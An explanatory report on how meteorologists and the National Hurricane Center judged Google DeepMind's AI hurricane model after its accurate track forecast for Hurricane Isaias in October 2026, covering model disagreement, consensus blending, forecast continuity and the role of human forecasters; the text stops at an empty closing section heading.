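# Meteorologists' reactions to Google DeepMind's forecast of Hurricane Isaias

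## Hurricane Isaias and the disagreement between the models

Hurricane Isaias, the first hurricane of the 2026 Atlantic season, formed in the south-western Gulf on 6 October and came ashore three days later near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm. While it crossed the Gulf, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US government office that issues official forecasts and warnings for Atlantic and eastern Pacific hurricanes, had two conflicting groups of computer forecasts. The established models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics, mostly predicted that the storm would head toward Louisiana or Mississippi. Newer models trained on past weather data, including one from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, predicted that it would head toward Alabama or the Panhandle. The newer models were more accurate, and DeepMind's was the most accurate.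 This result led meteorologists to discuss how good DeepMind's model is and how much to rely on it.

### The storm, 6 to 10 October

Meteorologists judge hurricane forecasts mainly on track and intensity. The track is the path of the storm's centre, and the intensity is its highest sustained wind speed, measured in knots or miles per hour (one knot is about 1.15 mph). A model can predict one well and the other poorly. Storms are also classified by intensity. A tropical depression has winds below 39 mph, a tropical storm has winds of at least 39 mph and gets a name, and a hurricane has winds of at least 74 mph.

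Isaias began as the ninth depression of the year. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) at 4 p.m. Central time on Tuesday 6 October, when the system was about 630 miles south-west of the mouth of the Mississippi, drifting east at 5 mph with 35 mph winds. The NHC forecast that it would become a tropical storm by early Wednesday and a hurricane on Thursday, and approach the northern Gulf coast on Friday. That timing held up well, but the landfall location was much less certain. Klos (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*, a report for the broadcaster WeatherNation, gave the NHC's initial landfall range as New Orleans to Panama City Beach, roughly 400 km of coast.

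By early Wednesday the depression had become Tropical Storm Isaias, according to ABC News' *Tropical Storm Isaias forecast to become a hurricane* (2026). That night an Air Force Reserve aircraft dropped an instrument package into the storm's south-western side and measured winds averaging 76 knots near the surface. Based on that reading, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) upgraded Isaias to a hurricane at 0330 UTC on 8 October (10:30 p.m. on Wednesday along the central Gulf coast). The NHC's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), a technical note in which the forecaster on duty explains the forecast, put the intensity at 70 knots (80 mph) and rising by 4 a.m. on Thursday.

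The water in the Gulf was at 30°C, and warm water feeds hurricanes. But vertical wind shear, the change in wind with height, was about 20 knots, and shear tilts and weakens storms. The NHC still expected Isaias to strengthen to just short of major hurricane status, then weaken somewhat in its last 12 to 24 hours over water as the shear rose to 40 or 50 knots.

Isaias grew somewhat stronger than that. At 7:20 a.m. on Friday 9 October, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) reported sustained winds of 120 mph, with the centre still 240 miles south of Pensacola. The storm weakened from Category 3 to Category 2 that afternoon, according to Miller's *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall* (2026), and crossed the coast near Destin at about 8:30 p.m. Central time. A second *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026), which the NHC issued at landfall, reported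 winds of 105 mph and a forward speed of 19 mph. Only 76 hours passed between the first advisory and landfall, so forecasters had to make any three-day forecast of the landfall within a few hours of the depression's forming.

The Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into Categories 1 to 5 by sustained wind alone. Category 2 covers 96 to 110 mph, and Category 3 starts at 111. On the morning Isaias reached Category 3, Gilbert and Waxman (2026) explained in *Hurricane Isaias strengthens into Category 3 with evacuations underway on Gulf Coast* that "major hurricane" is the formal term for Category 3 or higher. The news agency AFP called Isaias a "major storm" in its coverage of the AI forecasts. By the NHC's definition, Isaias was a major hurricane for part of Friday, over open water, but not at landfall, when its winds were about 6 mph below the threshold.

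Isaias did a great deal of harm even though it made landfall below major-hurricane strength. A weather station near Santa Rosa Sound, west of Destin, recorded a gust of 116 mph. The Associated Press' *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026) described roofs torn off buildings in both Pensacola and Panama City Beach, power cuts across Florida and Alabama, and two people killed by falling trees. The death toll rose over the following days. Rohrer's *The Panhandle continues to recover from Isaias as more deaths are reported* (2026) said that by 14 October Florida's governor had confirmed six deaths in that state, and crews were still clearing debris from smaller roads. Isaias weakened quickly and was no longer a hurricane by early Saturday, according to West Kentucky Star's *Isaias makes landfall near Destin as Category 2 hurricane*.

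### Two kinds of model, two coastlines

A physics-based model takes measurements of the present atmosphere, such as temperature, humidity, pressure and wind, and solves equations for motion and heat to predict what comes next. An AI model also starts from the present atmosphere, but it predicts the next state from patterns learned from past weather data, including thousands of earlier storms. Meszaros (2026) draws much the same contrast in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. The DeepMind model, part of Google's WeatherNext family, is an AI model built for tropical cyclones.

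Forecasting centres usually run both kinds of model as ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts, called members, for the same storm. They do this because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, and small errors in the starting picture grow as a forecast runs forward. The outcome looks fairly certain when the members stay close together, and less so when they spread over several states. But the spread reflects only the uncertainty that one model can represent, so two ensembles can each have a fairly narrow spread and still show the storm hitting different states.

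The physics-based and AI models disagreed about where and when Isaias would make landfall and how strong it would be. Michael Lowry, a Miami hurricane specialist who has advised the NHC, described the split a week after landfall in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). Physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would strike near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, while the AI models favoured a stronger, faster one heading for coastal Alabama or the Panhandle. The two main physics-based ensembles forecast landfall at least a full day too late. Meszaros reports that conventional models at first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model indicated the western Panhandle from the beginning.

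The National Hurricane Center's notes, written at the time, support later accounts of a split between the models. In its discussion from 4 a.m. on Thursday, some 40 hours before landfall, the center wrote that the physics-based models still lay farther west and the AI models farther east, and that this had barely changed since the previous round of forecasts. It also placed the DeepMind ensemble's average intensity near the top of the range for the coming day, so the difference in strength was visible beforehand too, at least for that model.

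The models divided by forecasting method, not by whether Google or a public weather service had built them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a physics-based ensemble and a newer AI ensemble, and the American Global Forecast System also comes in physics-based and AI versions. In Lowry's comparison, each AI version forecast the track of Isaias far better than its physics-based counterpart.

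### Why the track was hard to predict

A hurricane moves mostly with the broad winds around it, which forecasters call the steering flow. For most of its life Isaias moved slowly east or east-north-east across the southern Gulf. To reach the United States it had to turn toward the north, and the landfall point depended on when and how sharply it turned.

Two features of the atmosphere controlled the turn. The first was a ridge, an elongated area of high pressure, centred east of the Bahamas. Air in the northern hemisphere circulates clockwise around high pressure, so the wind blows from the south on the western side of a ridge. This ridge was building westward, which strengthened the southerly wind over the eastern Gulf. The second was a trough, an elongated area of low pressure some distance above the ground, which stretched across the northern Gulf coast. A new disturbance coming down from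 the Rocky Mountains was about to deepen it over east Texas. Air circulates anticlockwise around low pressure, so the wind ahead of a trough also tends to blow from the south or south-west. The ridge to the east and the trough to the north-west left a path north between them. The National Hurricane Center expected Isaias to turn north-east and then north over the next 24 to 48 hours.

Small differences in such a setting can produce large differences at the coast. On Thursday morning Isaias was moving east-north-east at 8 knots, which carried it about 13 km farther east every hour. If everything else had stayed the same, a turn 12 hours later would have shifted the rest of the track about 150 km east. A model that was slightly wrong about how fast the ridge was building or the trough was deepening could therefore forecast landfall in the wrong state.

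This also helps to explain why the western forecasts were the slow and weak ones. A slower storm covers less ground to the east before the southerly wind begins to steer it. Strength also matters, because a strong hurricane is tall and moves with the winds through most of the depth of the lower atmosphere, while a weak storm follows the winds nearer the surface. The higher winds over the Gulf that week blew more from the west, so a taller storm should have travelled farther east. This is textbook reasoning about hurricanes in general, and it does not show which error came first in any particular model.

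The NHC also expected the trough to capture Isaias once it was inland and bend its path back toward the west, over the Tennessee Valley. Where the storm turned while still over water mattered most for people on the coast.

### What a few hundred kilometres change

New Orleans is about 340 km west of Destin. A hurricane's worst effects fall on a much shorter stretch of coast than that, and they are more severe on one side of the centre than the other.

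The reason is storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by a storm's winds pushing water ashore. Winds circulate anticlockwise around a hurricane in the northern hemisphere, so when one arrives from the south, the winds on its eastern side blow from the sea onto the land and pile the water up, while those on the western side blow offshore. On Friday the meteorologist Alan Gerard relayed the official forecast of up to 9 feet of water above ground level near and east of the point where the eye would cross, as far as Grayton Beach, some 20 miles beyond Destin (Gerard 2026, *Isaias now a category 3 hurricane*). That evening a gauge at Panama City Beach, also on the eastern side, showed water 5.6 feet above the normal daily high tide. The National Hurricane Center treats that figure as a rough measure of how deep the flooding was on land nearby.

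If Isaias had made landfall in Louisiana or Mississippi, the highest water would have been much farther west. People there would have needed to leave, and many people around Destin could have stayed at home. Officials have to act before they know which forecast is right, because evacuating a coast takes time and has to finish before the strong winds arrive. The NHC normally aims to issue a hurricane warning about 36 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are due, and for Isaias the models' forecasts still differed at that point. By early Thursday the hurricane warning covered around 330 km of coast, from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the eastern edge of Bay County, Florida. The storm surge warning was even longer, reaching from the mouth of the Mississippi to Steinhatchee, on the Florida peninsula. Long warnings like these protect people if the forecast track is wrong, but they also alarm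 many who turn out to have been safe.

An error in timing is harder to guard against in this way. Lowry points out that it can endanger people who are still preparing or already on the road. Isaias arrived on Friday evening, but a household in Destin that had planned around the slower forecasts would have expected it on Saturday night or later, and might have set Friday aside to pack and board up windows.

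Differences much smaller than the one between Louisiana and Florida can matter too. The NHC's official forecast on Thursday morning already leaned toward the eastern group of models, but a line through its predicted positions meets the coast near the border between Alabama and Florida, about 100 km west of Destin. On that track, Pensacola would have been just east of the centre, with the wind pushing Gulf water toward the city. The centre actually passed 40 miles east of Pensacola, so the wind there blew offshore.

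## The view that this is the best hurricane model yet

Michael Lowry, who has advised the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the NHC, gave the DeepMind model its strongest praise. On 26 October he told Meszaros, for NPR, that it was "the best performing computer model that we've ever seen", and by a wide margin. Wallace Hogsett, formerly the NHC's top science officer, and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, were also impressed, though they put it more mildly. Isaias prompted these remarks, but most of them concern the model's performance since its first season, in 2025.

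### Lowry before and after landfall

Lowry writes the newsletter *Eye on the Tropics*, and the Miami television station Local 10 republishes his articles. He says he was the first to report on the model's performance in its opening season. In August 2025, Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that the new model had beaten many of the leading conventional ones in its most important test so far, but left open whether the success would continue.

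A year later Lowry had few doubts. On 10 September, nearly four weeks before Isaias formed, he wrote in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that the DeepMind model had the best track forecasts of any publicly available model that year. It also outperformed the NHC's official forecast, by up to 30% at five days. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC.

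Lowry gave reasons for caution in the same article. An NHC forecast aid called HCCA, which combines several models and corrects them according to their past performance, was predicting intensity better than DeepMind's model. And when Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii that week, the DeepMind forecasts at first varied widely from one run to the next, although their track errors were well below those of all the other forecasts.

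On the morning of 9 October, with Isaias about 200 miles from the coast, Lowry mentioned the model again in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast* (2026). He counted its 1,000-member ensemble among the best models for intensity. The ensemble showed Isaias staying at or near its peak until the last few hours before landfall. He cited this alongside a forecast from HAFS, the US government's specialised physics-based hurricane model, which brought the storm to about Category 4. He did not praise the DeepMind track forecast there.

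A week later, on 16 October, Lowry called the Isaias forecast "another huge win" for DeepMind. He wrote that three days ahead, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the closest to Destin. A forecast that early must date from about the time the depression formed, when the NHC's landfall range was still very wide. Lowry took his evidence from HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, whose analysis ranked every current version of the DeepMind model above the other ensembles.

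But he told Meszaros that many AI models are unproven, and that the two most accurate so far are Google's and the European Centre's.

### What "gold standard" means here

Lowry also called the DeepMind model the "gold standard" in his NPR interview. This is stronger praise than it may sound, because the phrase previously referred to the aids that human forecasters relied on most. As recently as June, Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) used it for corrected consensus models, a group that includes HCCA. In September Lowry called HCCA the "former gold-standard", and by late October the term referred to DeepMind's model.

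When one model's track is too far west and another's is too far east, their errors partly cancel in the average, so a good blend of models usually does better over a season than any of its members. A single model therefore rarely beats the blend on track, and this is the best argument for Lowry's verdict.

Nobody has run every old model on the storms of 2025 and 2026, so the claim that this is the best model "ever seen" relies partly on inference. Today's leading physics-based models are more accurate than the ones they replaced, and the DeepMind model has forecast storm tracks better than today's leaders for two seasons in a row. It is therefore very probably better than the older models too. The case is weaker for intensity. Lowry rated the model highly against specialised hurricane models such as HAFS, but said it was only keeping pace with the NHC's official forecast.

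He also made the model's record sound longer than it was when he told Meszaros that DeepMind had proven itself over "the last few years". Google has worked on AI weather forecasting for that long, but it announced its model for tropical storms and hurricanes in June 2025, and the model was in its second season when Isaias struck.

### A newcomer in first place

New hurricane models usually take years of refinement after their introduction, but McNoldy told Meszaros that this one came out "in first place" and that forecasters are not used to seeing "the new kid on the block" become the best so quickly. By the end of 2025 it was already among the best at predicting both a storm's path and its strength. A model can be good at only one of these. In 2025 the European Centre's AI model predicted paths very well, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple average of how past storms had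 behaved.

TechSpot (2025) reported that McNoldy had made a preliminary comparison of the accuracy of forecasts for 13 named storms from that season. The remark about first place is therefore a judgement on the model's debut, a year before Isaias, and would stand even if the Isaias forecast had been poor. McNoldy also said it was a little uncomfortable not to know why the model gets its answers right.

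Hogsett led the work of bringing AI models into the NHC's forecasting, and left in June 2026 to found and run HurriLab, a business that evaluates them. Speaking about AI models as a group, he told Lowry that no weather model will be perfect in his lifetime, but that he sees "a big jump in skill" by the standard of the past few decades. Lowry presents this as a comment on how accurate and consistent the AI models were during Isaias, though Hogsett's comparison covers a much longer period. Hogsett knows the older models well, which gives his opinion weight, but his work at the NHC and his business also give him an interest in the matter.

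### A decade's progress in a year

Lowry told NPR that AI developers are making advances in hurricane prediction in one year that would once have taken ten years or more. They can update a model in months or even weeks, while physics-based models get an update once a year at best.

The claim about updates is easy to believe. To improve a physics-based model, scientists often have to revise how it represents processes such as cloud formation, then test the change in long, expensive runs on a supercomputer. Developers of an AI model can retrain it on more or better data. Because each forecast needs little computing, they can quickly test the new version on several past seasons.

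Lowry had described an example in September. The European Centre's AI model badly underestimated the strength of storms, so in August 2026, in the middle of the hurricane season, its developers introduced a correction that cut intensity errors to a third of their previous size in tests on the storms of 2025. The correction applied only to the single forecast, so the AI ensemble, which forecasters find more useful, still underestimated storms' strength when Isaias formed. New systems have also arrived quickly. The European Centre launched its AI ensemble in July 2025, and the AI ensemble version of the American Global Forecast System followed in December. The National Weather Service, the NHC's parent agency, writes that new AI tools emerged more quickly in 2025 than ever before.

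But frequent updates do not guarantee better forecasts, so the claim about a decade needs separate evidence. In August, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reported that the model can give an extra day of warning. This means its three-day forecast is roughly as good as an older model's two-day forecast. By meteorologists' rule of thumb, weather forecasts gain about one day of useful range per decade. An extra day therefore represents about ten years of progress, so Lowry's figure looks reasonable.

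But the extra day is the developer's own figure, and much of the gain came at once, when a new kind of model appeared. Lowry was describing a yearly rate, which would require the model to improve by a similar amount every year. There is no evidence of that in the Isaias forecasts. In HurriLab's analysis, the current versions of the DeepMind model were practically tied, although one storm is far too small a sample to show a modest difference between them.

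The claim fits intensity less well. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros that errors in intensity forecasts are about half what they were at the time of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If errors halved at a steady rate over those 21 years, they fell by a little under 30% per decade, so a decade's progress in one year would mean cutting them by that much between one season and the next. The DeepMind model was roughly level with the official intensity forecast in September, so nothing Lowry reported suggests a jump of that size.

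### How the story reached the public

Lowry wrote on 16 October that AI hurricane models had "finally hit the mainstream", and he linked to two stories about the models and Isaias. CNN published one on 8 October, and the *New York Times* published the other on 9 October, the day the storm made landfall.

The press had taken an interest a year earlier. In early November, Semafor's *Google weather AI's 'gobsmacking' hurricane forecasts* (2025) ranked the DeepMind model first among 11 and the main US government model last. Gizmodo quoted Lowry's newsletter on how badly the American model had forecast Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that devastated Jamaica. The model's average error at five days was more than 500 miles. In late November, Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) told listeners that one model had got Melissa exactly right and that the future of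 forecasting was AI.

Isaias was the first hurricane to strike the United States in two years, and so the first since Google introduced the model. Lowry's *Mostly Quiet Start to October for the Atlantic* (2026) noted that the season had reached the end of September without a hurricane for the first time in the reliable records. American newsrooms had an important local storm to cover, and the models' forecasts differed in a way that was easy to show on a map.

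NPR's report, by Meszaros, followed on 26 October and appeared the same day on the websites of member stations across the country, including WLRN in Miami, WNYC in New York and KCBX in California. On 11 November the South African broadcaster eNCA carried a story by the news agency AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Its headline was more restrained than most of the coverage in 2025. Packie Young posted a comparison on the social network X, which Meszaros does not mention.

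All this coverage makes agreement among experts look broader than it is. The versions on NPR's member stations are copies of one story. Lowry gives his view in his own newsletter, on Local 10, and in Gizmodo's and NPR's stories, and McNoldy appears in both TechSpot's and NPR's. Both are well qualified and base their judgements on measured errors, but a reader who saw the verdict in five places may well have seen only these two people's opinions. Google did not answer Meszaros's questions for the NPR story.

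### Praise before landfall and praise after it

These statements are stronger evidence if they were made before the storm, because afterward everyone knows which model came closest. If the 11 models in Semafor's ranking were equally good, luck would still produce a winner for every hurricane, and a writer could then explain why that model was impressive. Someone who named the winner in advance would be right only about once in 11 storms.

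Praising the model before landfall was therefore riskier than praising it afterward. When CNN's story appeared on Thursday 8 October, the models' forecasts still differed. If Isaias had gone to Louisiana, a story about Google's promising AI model would have looked misguided. At that point, writers could report the model's prediction and past performance, but not whether the prediction was right.

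Lowry took the greater risk in his article of 10 September, because he singled out the DeepMind model before there was any storm in the Gulf to forecast. His judgement then held up during Isaias. However, the AI models all leaned one way and the physics-based models the other, so simply being on the correct side was closer to a coin toss than to picking one winner out of 11. Getting the time of landfall right to within a few hours, three days ahead, was much harder.

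The comments from 16 and 26 October, which include the most enthusiastic ones, came after the result was known. The models had produced their forecasts before the storm arrived, but knowing the result could have influenced which storm people chose to discuss, and Isaias made DeepMind's model look good. Figures for a whole season, such as Franklin's, are less exposed to this problem because they average over many storms, including those that nobody wrote about.

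## The National Hurricane Center's view: one strong model in a blend read by people

The leaders of the National Hurricane Center (NHC) agree that the DeepMind model forecast the track of Isaias better than other models, but they do not want to base their warnings on it alone. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros that every storm poses different problems, which is why "we take that consensus approach and use that blend of the best models". Brennan also said the DeepMind model needs more work, and that the NHC's blended forecast had predicted the strength of Isaias better.

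Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP in the story that eNCA carried on 11 November that the AI models "performed quite well for track" during Isaias and seem good at quickly predicting changes in complex steering patterns. Predicting those changes was the main difficulty with this storm. But Brown warned that any one model can change its forecast wildly from one run to the next. Hurricane specialists therefore use their experience to decide which models suit a given storm, and they blend those.

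Brennan and Brown claim that a combination of good models is safer than the best single model, and that a person should decide the official forecast. A computer can combine models without help, so evidence for blending doesn't necessarily support using human forecasters.

### How a consensus aid works

A consensus aid is a program that merges several models' forecasts into one. The simplest kind averages them. The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), named after the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project, adjusts each forecast for the model's usual error and gives more weight to models that have done well.

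Suppose three models forecast where a hurricane will cross a coast that runs west to east. The table shows distances from a town on that coast, and all the numbers are invented.

| Model | Forecast landfall | Usual error | Corrected landfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 km west | 60 km too far west | 140 km west | 20% |
| B | 100 km west | 20 km too far west | 80 km west | 30% |
| C | 20 km east | 10 km too far east | 10 km east | 50% |

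A plain average of the three original forecasts puts landfall 93 km west of the town. The corrected forecasts put it 140 km west (A), 80 km west (B) and 10 km east (C). Weighting them 20%, 30% and 50% gives 28 + 24 − 5, or 47 km west. A real aid repeats the calculation for every forecast time, using corrections and weights worked out from many earlier forecasts.

If the hurricane comes ashore 60 km west of the town, the consensus is off by 13 km and the best single model, B, is off by 40 km. If it comes ashore at the town, C is off by only 20 km, while the consensus is off by 47 km because A and B shift it west.

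Nobody knows beforehand which of these will happen, so forecasters count on the errors partly cancelling over many storms. Wallace Hogsett applied this reasoning to AI in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, an interview from before Hogsett left the NHC. Hogsett said that AI and physics-based models make different types of error because they work differently, so forecasters learn more about the uncertainty from having both.

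Errors do not cancel when most of the models in a blend make the same mistake. Both main physics-based ensembles put the landfall of Isaias too far west, so a blend that gave them a lot of weight would have been too far west as well. HCCA's corrections offer only limited protection because they come from past forecasts, and a model can go wrong in a new way.

### From trial to routine use

The NHC took up the DeepMind model quickly. Brown told AFP that the NHC began using AI models in operations in late June 2025, the same month Google announced its model. Hogsett described that season as "all about experimentation". The NHC and its partners tested the new tools before using any for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience, they began to consult the new tools alongside the older ones. AI models from the European Centre and the National Weather Service went through the same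 process.

In 2026 the NHC added the DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids for track and intensity. If HCCA is one of these, a forecaster who follows both HCCA and the DeepMind ensemble is partly counting the same forecast twice, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) call the average of the DeepMind ensemble GDMI, and by August they were referring to it routinely. The NHC's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 4* (2026), issued on 24 August, kept the track of that eastern Pacific storm closest to HCCA and GDMI. The NHC's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 9* (2026), issued the next day, put the official track between the two. So when Isaias formed six weeks later, forecasters were already in the habit of looking to these two aids first.

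### How the official forecast moved east

The official forecast for Isaias moved toward the AI models in steps. At 4 a.m. Central time on Wednesday 7 October, the NHC expected the storm to be near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday, according to Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a web page that republishes NHC data. Mobile is about 150 km west of Destin and roughly midway between Destin and New Orleans, where an even mix of the eastern and western forecasts might have put the storm.

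Six hours later the NHC shifted its track east. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reported that the new track still lay west of both GDMI and HCCA. The physics-based models were farther west, and forecasters generally avoid large sudden changes, so a partial move was to be expected.

The NHC issued watches that morning, before the models agreed. EconoTimes reported that the eastern forecasts, which showed a stronger and faster storm, led to the decision. A hurricane watch normally goes out 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are due, and a faster storm brings those winds sooner, so if the eastern forecasts were right, people needed the watch on Wednesday. The AI models therefore influenced the public alerts while the official track was still some distance from theirs.

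By 10 p.m. on Wednesday the NHC was issuing warnings and giving more weight to GDMI and HCCA. At 4 a.m. on Thursday the forecaster on duty, Papin, kept almost the same track. The models were still split, and Papin wrote in the NHC's seventh discussion of the storm that the forecast continued to rely more on GDMI and HCCA because they had been "our best performing track guidance this year".

The discussion ends with a list of predicted positions. Papin put the centre at 28.4°N, 87.6°W at 1 p.m. on Friday and at 31.0°N, 87.6°W, already inland, at 1 a.m. on Saturday. The longitude is the same at both times, so the predicted path runs due north and meets the coast at about 30.3°N, near Orange Beach, Alabama. This landfall point is a calculation from those positions, not the NHC's own verification of the forecast.

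That point is 1.9 degrees north of the Friday position, out of the 2.6 degrees the storm was forecast to move north in 12 hours. At a constant speed, the storm would have covered this distance in 73% of that time, or about eight and three-quarter hours, and come ashore at about 9:45 p.m. on Friday. It came ashore at about 8:30 p.m. (*Hurricane Isaias makes landfall in western Florida Panhandle as Category 2 storm* (Boggs, 2026) gives 8:35). The forecast, made about 40 hours ahead, therefore put landfall a little over an hour too late.

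The predicted landfall location was less accurate, about 105 km too far west. Destin is at about 86.5°W, 1.1 degrees east of the predicted path, and a degree of longitude at that latitude is about 96 km. Forecasters usually compare the predicted and actual positions at the same moment, and at 8:30 p.m. the predicted centre was still some 30 km offshore. Measured that way, the track error was about 115 km. The NHC rounds its positions to a tenth of a degree, so these figures could be wrong by several kilometres.

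The NHC got most of the benefit of the AI forecasts by leaning toward them. Its forecast was much better than the main physics-based ensembles would have given, but it was probably less accurate than if the NHC had fully followed the DeepMind model, which Lowry ranked closest to Destin.

### Hurricane Lowell and the case for a steady forecast

Brennan told Meszaros that one thing human forecasters provide is "continuity". Forecasters use the word to mean changing a forecast gradually. The NHC issues a new forecast every six hours during a hurricane, and a model's track can swing one way and then back again between updates. A county deciding whether to evacuate cannot reverse its decision every six hours, so forecasters like to see whether a sudden change lasts before they fully adopt it.

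Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in September 2026, shows both the benefit and the drawback. Lowry describes the storm in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the version published by the Miami station WPLG (Local 10). In the three days before its closest approach, Lowell's track shifted well to the east, which suddenly put the westernmost islands at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind's forecasts have a low average error, but for Lowell they were erratic at first and settled on the eastward trend only at the weekend, while the NHC's moved east gradually.

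James Franklin, who compiled the error figures, also charted successive forecasts for the time of Lowell's closest approach. He thought the official forecast had "homed in" on the track faster than the DeepMind model, with more consistent timing. This is compatible with the model's lower errors, because those figures cover many forecasts for many different times, not just the one in the chart.

A forecast that jumps between updates can still be more accurate than a steady one. Suppose one forecast puts landfall 50 km too far west and then, in its next update, 50 km too far east, while another stays 80 km too far west. The first has smaller errors, but its landfall point moves 100 km between updates. An official deciding whether to close a bridge may prefer the second, particularly if its likely error is well within the area under warning.

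Lowry wrote that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. This can delay good information as well as filter out bad information. In early September 2025, the NHC was watching a patch of disturbed weather in the Atlantic labelled Invest 91L. According to WPLG's *Forecast Falter* (2025), the NHC's estimate of the chance that it would develop had reached 90% by Friday morning, even though the DeepMind model and a few others had abruptly stopped predicting development overnight. Those models were right, and by late Friday all the others had stopped predicting it too. The NHC cut its estimate rapidly on Saturday and removed the system from its map that day.

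Waiting did little harm in that case, because the surprise was that no storm formed. It would have done more harm if the sudden change had correctly shown a hurricane turning toward a town. A forecaster cannot tell from a single sudden change whether it is an error or an early correction, so the right amount of caution depends on how often that model's sudden changes prove right. Forecasters have had less than two full seasons to learn this about the DeepMind model.

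Isaias offers little support for the argument for continuity. According to the analysis Lowry published a week after landfall, the DeepMind forecasts were both accurate and consistent throughout the storm's time in the Gulf, so forecasters had no large swings in that model's track to smooth out.

### Live observations and hazards

Brown also told AFP that an algorithm can show the probability of a track but does not use live aircraft and satellite data to determine the storm's current structure, as specialists do.

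In the Thursday morning discussion, for example, Papin drew on measurements from a government research aircraft flying inside Isaias. Its tail radar measured winds of up to 80 knots about 500 metres above the sea. Winds are slower near the surface, so Papin used experimental data that convert such readings to a height of 10 metres, and these supported an official intensity of 70 knots. The radar also showed that the storm still leaned to the north with height, though less than the day before. The eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the eye, kept forming and breaking down. Papin used these observations, along with the warm water and expected wind shear, to judge how much Isaias would strengthen.

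Brown's contrast is a little too sharp, because observations do reach an AI model indirectly. Weather centres use them to build the model's starting picture of the atmosphere. The specialist still has more detailed and more recent information, since a global picture shows little of a structure as small as an eyewall, and an aircraft can send back a reading after a model run has started. That information helps most in judging a storm's current position and strength, but less in predicting how winds over a large part of North America would steer Isaias over the next two days, which is what the models disagreed about.

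People also cannot tell from a forecast track what will happen to them. Brennan said that NHC staff use their expertise to translate the forecast into hazards, which are what people need to pay attention to. The NHC's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) describes these hazards. It was issued at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, when Isaias was a weak tropical storm with 45 mph winds, more than 500 miles from the mouth of the Mississippi. The advisory gives surge heights of 5 to 7 feet above ground from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida, and 3 to 5 feet on either side of that stretch. According to the advisory, tropical-storm conditions could begin around midday on Friday, and parts of the coast could get up to 10 inches of rain.

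Destin was inside the 5-to-7-foot zone and under a hurricane watch more than 58 hours before the storm arrived. The official track then pointed well to the west, but a resident who acted on the watch would have prepared for the right hazard on the right day. The watch covered about 400 km of coast, as far west as Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, so Destin still had notice despite a track error of 100 km or so.

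Computers may take over more of this translation. The DeepMind model already forecasts a storm's rainfall as well as its track and intensity. Hogsett expects forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes from AI models, which would help them estimate the risk of each hazard. Someone would still have to decide how high the chance of flooding in Destin must be before telling people to leave, which depends on how they weigh a needless evacuation against a missed one.

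### When the model is more accurate than the forecasters

The DeepMind model has had lower track errors than the official forecast for two seasons in a row. In Local 10's ranking for the Atlantic in 2025, the model came first, the official forecast second and HCCA third. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett urged people to focus on the official forecast because it was more skilful and consistent than any individual model, but that no longer holds for track.

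NHC forecasters can consult the DeepMind model before they issue their own forecast. If they had copied its track every time, their average error over those seasons would have been about the same as the model's. Their departures from it, whether for continuity or because other models disagreed, therefore made the track forecast worse on average. So far, average track error does not support using a blend over the DeepMind model alone.

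A better defence of blending is that it protects against a rare large failure. Hogsett said that the physics-based models did better than the AI models in some cases in 2025, and that fully evaluating a new model takes a long time. A forecaster who always copied the DeepMind track would do better in most storms but might do very badly in one where the model went wrong. A large error on a populated coast could outweigh many small gains over open water. Two seasons of storms are too few to show how often the model fails badly, and therefore how much accuracy is worth giving up for this protection.

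Brown also told AFP that physics-based models provided the baseline on which the AI models were trained. AI models learn largely from reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather that scientists make by combining decades of observations with a physics-based model. This is a good reason to keep developing physics-based models, but not to give them much weight in the forecast for a particular storm.

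The NHC already gives the DeepMind model considerable weight. During Isaias it relied on GDMI and HCCA even though the main physics-based models disagreed, and Brennan's team regularly sends Google feedback to help improve the model. The remaining disagreement is about how closely to follow the model, and whether forecasters should shift the official track toward the model's track all at once.

Lowry, who praises the model more than anyone, does not think it will replace forecasters either. He told Meszaros that he feels no "existential crisis" about AI and considers it "a boon for our business". In his September article he described model output as raw material that a forecaster has to interpret and make usable for people in danger. Hogsett's answer to whether AI would eventually replace human hurricane forecasters was "a resounding 'no'", because the growing number of tools needs experts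 to make sense of them. They all interpret forecasts or evaluate models for a living, so they have a personal stake in whether AI replaces forecasters. But Lowry and Franklin also publicised the figures in which the model beat the human forecasters, which makes their support for a human role more credible.

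## Unease about a model that cannot explain itself

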